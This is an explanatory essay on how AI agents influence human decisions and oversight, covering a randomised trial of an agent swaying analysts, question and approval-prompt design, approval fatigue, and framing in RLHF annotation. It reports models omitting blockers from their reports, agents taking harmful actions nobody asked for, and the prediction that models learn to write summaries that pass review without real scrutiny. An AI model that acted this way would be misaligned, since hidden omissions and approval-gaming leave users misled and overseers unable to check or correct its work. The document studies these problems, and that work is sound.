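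Across the four decisions about method, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. To see how large an effect this implies, call the two options A and B. Half the agents favour each, so

agreement = ½ × P(A chosen | agent favours A) + ½ × P(B chosen | agent favours B).

Anyone who does not choose A chooses B, so the last probability equals 1 − P(A chosen | agent favours B). Substituting this and rearranging gives

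Analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, so their probability of choosing A was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured A than when it favoured B (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72).

Switching the agent's lean from B to A therefore raised the share of analysts choosing A by 72 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 60 to 83 points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Analysts agreed with the agent most often on how to measure productivity (92%) and how to weight farms (90%), and less often on which method of comparison to use (82%) and which farms to cover (81%). By the same formula, the effects on these decisions range from 62 to 84 points.

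The difference between 86 and 72 comes from agreement by luck. If no analyst ever chooses an option just because the agent opposes it, then in 72 of every 100 decisions the analyst would go whichever way the agent leaned. In the other 28, the analyst would choose the same option regardless, and the agent's lean, set by a coin flip, would match that option in 14, bringing the total to 86. If some analysts did react against the agent, its lean determined more than 72 of the decisions.

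Without the coin flips, the same 86% would have been little evidence that the agent influenced the analysts. KIberblick reports that the agent, when run with no assigned lean, settled on the same set of options in 91% of runs. Analysts who agreed with that agent might have followed it, or they might have liked the same options for the same reasons.

The effect is much larger than the 9 to 19 points estimated for gain and loss wording, or the 26 to 34 points between opposite defaults in the American end-of-life trials. But the agent stated a preference, argued for it in conversation and wrote the code for the analysis, which is far more than rewording a sentence or ticking a box. It also usually spoke first, which may have added some of the anchoring seen with the wildlife photographs. The trial measured these influences together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

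### From the analysis to the recommendation

The researchers registered four estimates, meaning they filed a public plan for calculating them. Registration makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result, although they filed the plan only after the first 17 participants had started. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the lean had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

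| What the lean might affect | Estimated effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four decisions about method | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after having taken one | +53 points | < 0.001 |

When the agent favoured a roll-out, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. This difference was not statistically significant, but fifty people making one recommendation each are too few to either establish or rule out a sizeable effect.

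By this stage, the lean could influence the analysts less, because they already had an estimate and the board had told them what size of benefit would justify the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

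The 82% figure comes from an exploratory, unregistered analysis, so it needs confirmation in a new trial. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves only about three analysts for each. The explanation is still plausible: the leans changed the methods, the methods changed the estimate, and the board's threshold turned the estimate into a recommendation.

If this is right, an agent can leave the final decision to a person and still strongly influence it. The care-planning assistant might never say whether the father should move. But while preparing the comparison, it might suggest to his daughter that they count only serious falls, or look five years ahead instead of one. She could agree to each suggestion as a technical choice and then find that one option looked clearly better.

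### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

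Their confidence did not reveal the agent's influence either. Analysts who followed the lean on all four decisions about method rated their confidence in their conclusion at an average of 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once.

Turner takes this to mean that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, which seems right. The 15% figure shows that the written justifications mostly left out the agent's part, which is a problem for a board trying to judge how independent the advice is. It does not show that 85% of the analysts were unaware of that part, because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and people who learn a good argument from a colleague often repeat it without naming the colleague.

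The ownership question addressed the agent's role more directly, and nearly half the analysts did not call the recommendation more their own. Those who did may have been right, because a person can accept someone else's argument and make the conclusion her own. But because each analyst had worked with only one version of the agent, none of them could tell how likely they were to have chosen differently if the agent had leaned another way.

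A study of estate agents, described by The Transmitter, provides clearer evidence of professionals misjudging an influence on them. Researchers gave the estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. They had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price swayed them as much as it did students. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

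People may also fail to notice when an adviser is working against them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 participants, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The participants rated their options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision.

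That experiment treated the option the researchers considered best as something like a correct answer. But it still suggests that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI system hasn't influenced their judgment. Patients were equally content with opposite end-of-life forms, which is a similar reason for doubt.

### Persuasion, saved effort or lost independence

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. There is a reasonable case that they were persuaded. The agent argued honestly for defensible options, so accepting its arguments would not have been a mistake. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and the agent may have pointed out things in the data that they had missed.

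The analysts also had reason to think the agent was competent. 新智元 reports that a blind review found serious errors in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent, compared with 6 of the 11 done without AI. Analysts who used the agent also worked faster, taking a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked. Being good at code also doesn't make an agent a better judge of whether small farms should count as much as large ones.

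The problem with the case for persuasion is that the analysts mostly heard one side. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Nothing warned the analysts to withhold judgment until they had heard the other side, though as specialists they might have been expected to know some of the opposing arguments already.

Other details suggest that many analysts were saving effort. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave it to the agent to carry out. The agent argued for changing two of the plan's decisions, and the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

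Going along with an agent can be sensible when either option is acceptable, but it is risky when one of them is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise were more often willing to finish less so that they could check the agent's work.

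In Anthropic's trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because a sample of 50 can reveal only large differences between subgroups. Experts may also resist an agent's errors better than its preferences between two sound methods.

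The best evidence on whether the agent displaced independent judgment comes from 38 cases in which analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. So the agent also influenced analysts who already had a view. But these cases do not show whether the analysts were convinced by a good counterargument or just gave way.

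The registered estimate about conflicting recommendations could have been more revealing. If an analyst estimates a benefit well below the board's threshold but recommends a roll-out because the agent favours one, she has put the agent's view ahead of her own evidence, which is hard to call reasonable persuasion. The estimated effect of 23 points was in that direction, but it was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

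The repeated arguments also do not show whether the analysts were convinced. Convinced analysts would repeat the agent's reasons, but analysts who had gone along without much thought could do the same, because they too needed something to write and had heard those reasons most recently.

A further trial could separate these explanations by changing what the agent tells people. Some analysts could see only its preference, some its preference with reasons, and some the best case for each option. If the preference alone had nearly the same effect as the preference with reasons, the arguments could account for little of the agent's influence. Researchers could also tell some analysts, before they made their final choices, that a coin flip had decided which side the agent took. Analysts who had trusted the agent's judgment would then have a strong reason to change their minds, while those who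 had weighed its arguments would have little reason to, because the arguments would be as good as before.

### From methods to moral choices

The researchers acknowledge that they explicitly told the agent to take a side, and that they tested only one task, with synthetic data. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agent without such instructions might argue less persistently or mention alternatives more often, and so might influence users less. It would still have preferences, as the 91% figure shows, and they would push most users in the same direction. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, in which separate analyses agree because the same agent shaped them all.

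The decisions were also methodological, not moral. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes such choices as depending on the experience and values of the person making them. The weighting of farms comes closest to a value question, since it partly concerns whose gains should count for more, but the analysts were working for an imaginary board and had no farm of their own at stake. People making decisions about their own parents may hold firmer views than the analysts did, or they may be more grateful to be told what to do.

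Randomising which option the assistant favours would work just as well for moral choices. Among families for whom both options were defensible, an agency could have its care-planning assistant make an honest case for the residence to a random half and for staying at home to the other half. If 65% of families followed the assistant, the effect would be 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 30 percentage points. Using real families would raise an ethical problem, because the agency would be choosing its advice at random, so researchers would probably have to begin with hypothetical cases.

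The researchers suggest reducing the influence they found by having agents present the strongest case for each option or ask users for their own view first. In the 38 cases where analysts had already taken a side, the lean's effect was 53 points, compared with 72 overall, which gives some idea of what asking first might achieve. But the analysts chose when to speak up, so those who did so early may simply have been surer of their views. Even if speaking first caused the whole reduction, most of the agent's influence would remain.

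## Multiple-choice questions and approval prompts in coding agents

Programmers use Claude Code, the agent in Anthropic's trial, to write and run software every day. It can ask them a multiple-choice question when a task could go in several directions, or ask permission for a specific action, such as deleting a file. Most of the choices it gives them are technical, but the messages have a fixed format, which makes it easy to see who decides each part of a message.

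### Who writes the question

Claude Code asks multiple-choice questions through a tool named AskUserQuestion, which Anthropic describes in its documentation for developers who build the agent into their own applications. A single message can hold up to four questions.

| Part of the message | Content | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The text the user reads | The model |
| Options | Two to four choices, each with a label | The model |
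| Multiple selection | Whether the user may pick more than one option | The model |
| Preview | A mock-up of an option, such as a page layout | The model, if the developer has switched previews on |
| "Other" | A box for free text | The developer |
| Answer | The label of the chosen option, or the user's own words | The user |

Developers display the message and pass back the answer, but they can't add their own questions to it. The model also decides whether to ask at all. Helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task cannot use the tool, so the main agent has to relay any questions from their work to the user.

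OpenAI added a similar tool to its own coding agent, Codex, in January 2026. Its specification, in Rao's *Feat: request user input tool* (2026), also limits the length of each part. The model writes a heading of up to 12 characters and a one-sentence question. If it offers options, it writes two or three, each with a label of one to five words and one short sentence about the impact or tradeoff.

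These limits keep the message short but force the model to leave things out. If the care-planning assistant used this format, it could head its question "Dad's safety" or "Dad's home". Both fit into 12 characters, and either would tell the daughter what the decision was about before she read the options. The sentence under each option could mention the risk of falls and her father's forty years in the house, but would have little room for anything else, such as how often she could visit.

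Anthropic acknowledges that the model's options won't always cover what users want, so it suggests the "Other" box. But the box will mostly help people who already have another option in mind.

### Marking one option as recommended

The Codex specification instructs the model to "put the recommended option first" and to add "(Recommended)" to its label. That option then has both an explicit recommendation and the advantage of being first. If the program initially highlights the first option, so that pressing Enter accepts it, the recommended option is also the default.

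The label is useful because the agent has often read far more of the code than the user, and a programmer choosing between two databases may want its opinion. The label also shows users that the agent has a preference. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts had to infer the system's preference from its arguments.

The recommendation label is harder to justify on a value question. The specification calls for the tradeoff of each option but not the reason for the recommendation, so a user may not learn which consideration decided it. It also doesn't cover cases where the model has no good grounds for preferring either option, so a model that follows the instruction literally will recommend one anyway.

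A company could separate the effect of the label from the effect of good advice by putting the label on a randomly chosen option in questions where the model rates the options almost equally. It could then use the calculation from Anthropic's trial to work out how large the label's effect is.

### Questions that expired after a minute

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited 60 seconds for the user to answer a question, then answered it itself and carried on. Earlier versions had waited indefinitely. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, the company had not documented the change. Users told each other how to switch off the time limit in a GitHub thread that drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments.

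*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how its author took a few seconds to think about a question, then looked back to find that the agent had already picked an answer and started work. This happened three times before he looked for the cause. He writes of the 60-second limit, "I've spent longer than that picking a lunch order." In an online discussion, other users objected that Anthropic had changed a tool they relied on without mentioning it in the list of changes. Some also complained that the program treated a click as an answer when they only meant to bring the window to the front.

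Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool and made the change, apologised in the same discussion. He had added the timer because users complained that questions were unexpectedly holding up long jobs. He had not intended the tool as a "safety gate", but accepted that some people had come to use it as one, and that the timer should have been optional and announced. One commenter had also run into the original problem, having left the agent to work for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question.

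Shihipar also wrote that feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but Anthropic's staff may not be typical users. Members of the Claude Code team told the blogger Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses "auto mode", in which the agent works without asking for approval at each step. People who rarely watch the agent have more to gain from a timer than people who sit in front of it and think about its questions.

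Anthropic reversed the change in a version that Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. According to Anthropic's release notes, questions no longer continue automatically unless the user turns on a time limit. Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the new setting defaults to "never" and that users can change it to a period such as one, five or ten minutes. When the time runs out, the agent adopts whichever option is selected on the screen. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a team cannot impose it through a shared project file.

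### Why a timeout is a default

When the agent waits indefinitely for an answer, the default is that work stops, which can waste an overnight run. With a time limit, the default is one of the options. If the model's recommended option is listed first and already selected, it becomes the answer when time runs out, to a question the model wrote with options the model chose.

Other defaults work partly because changing them takes effort, but a timeout also imposes the default on people who are still reading or thinking. This is particularly awkward for value questions, because the users who take the choice most seriously are the most likely to run out of time. A minute may be plenty for choosing a file format, but the daughter would need longer to decide where her father should live, and she might want to ring him first.

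There are ways to make waiting for an answer less burdensome. Anthropic's documentation describes how a developer can close the agent while a question is open and resume the saved session when the answer arrives. In Codex, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes "sensible assumptions" where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions.

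This is a better design than a fixed timer, but the model has to judge which decisions are consequential. For software, it can check whether a step is easy to undo, but how much a value question matters depends on what the user cares about, which is what the agent was asking.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Approval prompts leave the user less to decide, because the agent proposes a single action and the user allows or refuses it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. They note that users turn into "OK-button machines", and that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

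Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users could approve that many, because most of the commands are probably safe and routine. If only one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. Users don't agree to everything, however, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and it concerns the direction of the work instead of one command.

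A high approval rate isn't evidence of framing either, because it doesn't come from comparing different wordings. Inattention is a different problem. People who don't read a prompt can't be swayed by its wording, so better wording would do little for them, but they may still be influenced by whichever button is easiest to press.

To measure inattention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the system never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The automated classifier that checks commands in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened.

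The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who got through the most prompts were also the least careful. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had little to lose. People may well pay more attention when a wrong click could delete their own work.

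### Why people approve without reading

Interviews support that last point. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Several interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a closed-off environment where it could do little damage. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

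About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read each request before approving it and found this exhausting.

Skipping a prompt can therefore be a reasonable way to save attention for other decisions, but people do not always focus on the riskiest ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including reading files that contain passwords and running destructive commands. About 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents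 wrote, which was not clearly different from the 67% among the other developers.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. Developers reported their own habits, so the true rates may be higher.

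Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a user who rejects one command may object to that command or to the whole approach, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because of how companies design agents, not because users are careless. Good oversight requires attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing and enough skill to spot a mistake. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well. Since the agent does the work, they also get less practice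 at the skills they would need to correct it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it becomes more reliable.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer uses approvals as a sign of good work when training the next model, approvals from tired people count as much as approvals from alert ones. The model may then learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without much scrutiny. This part of the argument is a prediction, and they present no measurements of it.

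The evidence for the rest is uneven. Anthropic's trial fits the claim about attention within a session, but it doesn't show what happens to skills over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues' claims about those skills rely partly on developers' own accounts and on early findings from activities very different from approving commands, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

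They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent expects the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. This difference makes overseeing an agent harder, but it doesn't mean people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users have adapted by avoiding the questions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line program had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

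### The case for asking less often

Asking people to approve each command gives little protection if they approve nearly everything and miss most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic drew this conclusion in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. In auto mode, a classifier lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

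Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run for longer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

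Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer sign-offs. They suggest letting software check whatever needs no judgment and grouping related actions for a person to review together. But they would use the attention this saves to make the remaining questions more demanding. Users might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single proposal. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention, which is essentially what Anthropic did in its trial. They concede that people may dislike such measures.

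Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer unwanted actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to another model. For most rules, participants had chosen "ask", which put off the decision until they were busy and did not necessarily make it easier.

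In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. Ambiguous instructions are also the most likely to contain an overlooked value question, since the user may not have noticed that there was anything to decide.

### Obstacles missing from the report

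An agent also shapes the user's next decision through what it reports when it finishes or gets stuck. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

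Suppose an agent has to compare a company's sales in two regions but cannot open the file for one of them. If it estimates the missing figures and doesn't say so, the user will choose between the regions without knowing they have a third option, to find the file and rerun the comparison. An approval prompt does not protect the user, because they can only approve or reject what the agent has reported.

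OpenAI's tests measured what the models left out, not how users reacted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers reported a related problem, saying that agents often claimed to have completed work when parts of it were missing or broken. In software, a failed test may later reveal the gap, but no such failure would reveal the omission if the care-planning assistant could not reach the night-care service and left that option out.

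### From permissions to value questions

The question tool's format also works unchanged for value questions. A model can fill in the heading, labels and one-sentence tradeoffs as easily for a choice about an elderly parent as for a choice of database. In both cases, a time limit would turn a lack of response into an answer.

Fatigue is less certain to carry over to value judgments. People tire of permission prompts because they are frequent and nearly always harmless, whereas a question about a parent's care is rare and obviously important. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage more when a question concerns the direction of the work. But an assistant that asked the daughter about every meal, visit and medicine could wear her out too, before it asked about the residence.

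Planted errors would be of limited use for studying moral choices. Anthropic could count the testers' mistakes because the commands were clearly dangerous. A researcher could add an outrageous option to a moral choice to check that people were reading, but someone who rejects it might still choose an option because it is labeled "recommended" when both options are defensible.

A classifier can recognise that a command would permanently delete a database, but it can't determine from the command whether the daughter would accept a higher risk of falls to keep her father at home, so it can't replace her judgment either. The argument for asking less often is therefore strongest for routine permissions, and it partly depends on saving people's attention for choices like hers. Inferring her priorities from prompts she has already approved would be risky, because she may have approved them out of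 tiredness.

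## Asking people which outcome is better in order to train a model

The daughter's choice of residence settles where one man will live. Developers also ask people for value judgments to train a model, and those answers influence many later decisions that no person sees. If the wording of the question shifted the answers, the model learns that shift too.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators look at two outputs, such as two replies to the same message, and say which is better. From their choices, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every output a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, the standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

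P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The logistic function converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that an annotator picks one over the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores until the formula gives the annotators' actual choices the highest possible probability. They then train their system to produce outputs that score well, including in situations that no annotator judged.

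Suppose again that 70% of families choose the residence after reading about the risk of falls, and 50% after reading about the chance of avoiding them. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives the residence a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, with the first wording and no lead with the second. The formula has no term for the wording, so the whole 0.85 is counted as a merit of the residence. Collecting more answers with the same wording would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise without correcting this error.

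### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the wording on purpose. Their participants compared short paths of a vehicle in a simple driving game. The vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. The researchers taught participants these values beforehand and so knew the scores that the learning algorithm was supposed to recover, which developers normally don't know.

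People can judge a path in at least two ways. Its partial return is the sum of the points collected along it. Its regret is the number of points lost through the driver's decisions, compared with the best possible driving. In the paper's example, one path collects more points while the other shows better driving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One path spends three moves driving away from the goal to pick up a coin, and the other spends three moves driving towards the goal.

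| | Path to the coin | Path towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most points still available afterwards | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Total | 39 | 44 |
| Regret (best possible total of 44, minus the total) | 5 | 0 |

The logistic formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the path to the coin if they go by partial return, but fewer than 1% will if they go by regret. The algorithm has to assume one or the other. If it assumes partial return when people are actually rejecting the path to the coin because it is bad driving, it will wrongly infer that coins have negative value.

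In one of the experiments, three groups of nine people judged the same pairs of paths, and only the question differed:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the neutral version)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (meant to encourage partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (meant to encourage regret)

The question about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but this could have been chance. People already tended towards regret with the neutral question, which left less room for a shift.

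A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers again asked one group about decision-making. They asked another, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider how much the path had improved the vehicle's prospects, luck included. Neither question significantly shifted answers in the intended direction, but the second significantly shifted them towards regret. With such small groups and several tests, that shift may be due to chance, but it suggests that even careful askers can misjudge the effect of their wording.

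Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves, so they do not see this as tampering. Every algorithm has to assume some way that values lead to choices, and they would rather ask people to choose in that way than have their choices misinterpreted. In the original game, the scores learned from each reworded question produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the neutral question. In the game with tunnels, the results were mixed. The researchers also point out that different questions can elicit different information, all of it true. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is still a poor decision, so an algorithm could learn more from both kinds of question than from either one alone.

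This is a good reason not to assume that a plain question is a fair one. When people are asked "Which path do you prefer?", they have to choose a way of judging, and the algorithm has to infer which one they chose. But the game had an agreed aim, and the researchers could check the learned scores against the true ones. On moral questions, people often disagree about how to judge. One family may judge a care decision by how it turned out, and another by whether it was reasonable at the time. Asking both about "immediate outcomes" would settle that disagreement for them without telling them.

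The distinction between partial return and regret also matters less for chatbots, because their annotators mostly compare single replies, not sequences of decisions. Other parts of the message can still influence annotators. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car, and leading them to expect more or less of the car's abilities changed which videos they preferred. Earlier research that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want it to have.

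### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't already hold the values they are asked to express, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers.

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. Such people may answer to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers months apart were only weakly related. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a 1982 review by Kalton and Schuman, describes a survey about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion anyway, but at most 10% did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. Annotators who have to choose between two replies may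 not have a "no opinion" option.

A constructed preference is different because the person does respond to something real. Someone who reads a cautious answer to a political question may find it balanced one day and evasive the next. Both judgments reflect things she cares about, but which one she gives depends on what she happens to notice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can sometimes learn from such answers. An annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the logistic formula can represent as a lead of about 1.1 points.

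Developers can check whether an annotator's answers are consistent by repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options or asking about the same value through a different example. These tests would not reveal that annotators understand the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent.

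In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example, with one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" (10, 50 and 100) |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model (87 and 54) |
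| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message (47 and 1) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person (63 and 85) |

These numbers cover only inconsistent answers, so they do not mean that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of what people could reasonably care about. They treat a greeting as too trivial for people to have a real preference about, but someone might rate it by comparing it with the replies they had just read.

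The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. When the researchers judged two requests to have the same meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that was worded in terms of maximising the reactor's power output. The second wording sounds more like ordinary engineering, so the two requests may not be strictly equivalent. This makes the 100-point gap easier to understand, but the gap is still worrying for anyone training a safety filter on the ratings.

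The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the requests. For example, if three of five people call a request harmless and the filter removes two of those three, the verdict becomes "harmful" by two votes to one.

This shows that a developer's choice of whose answers to keep can change what a model learns about harm, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Removing people at random would also flip some narrow majorities. And people who rate nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to differ, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Filtering would then favour strict raters even if they hadn't thought harder about the requests.

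Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain all the inconsistencies in annotators' answers, because even annotators who pass attention checks are inconsistent. They say more elaborate statistical models could account for some of the noise, but would still treat an answer with no opinion behind it as weak evidence of a real opinion. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting answers by consistency would produce better reward models.

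### How bad labels affect a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much unreliable labels matter by swapping "better" and "worse" on some pairs in a widely used set of human comparisons. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin by which a small reward model scored the preferred reply above the other. For a larger model, halving the margin took 33%. The usual check, how often the model scores the preferred reply higher, showed little sign of the problem. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's result on that check fell by less than one percentage point.

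Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The wording of a question is also likely to have the most influence on close calls. Framing could be harder to deal with than the errors in this experiment, because random swaps pull the difference between two scores towards zero, while consistent wording pushes answers in one direction and can create a difference that wasn't there.

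Wu also had 50 annotators choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. Four times per annotator, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had selected. The annotators missed 91% of these swaps. One had picked a reply that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the other reply, which was factually wrong, as "specific and accurate".

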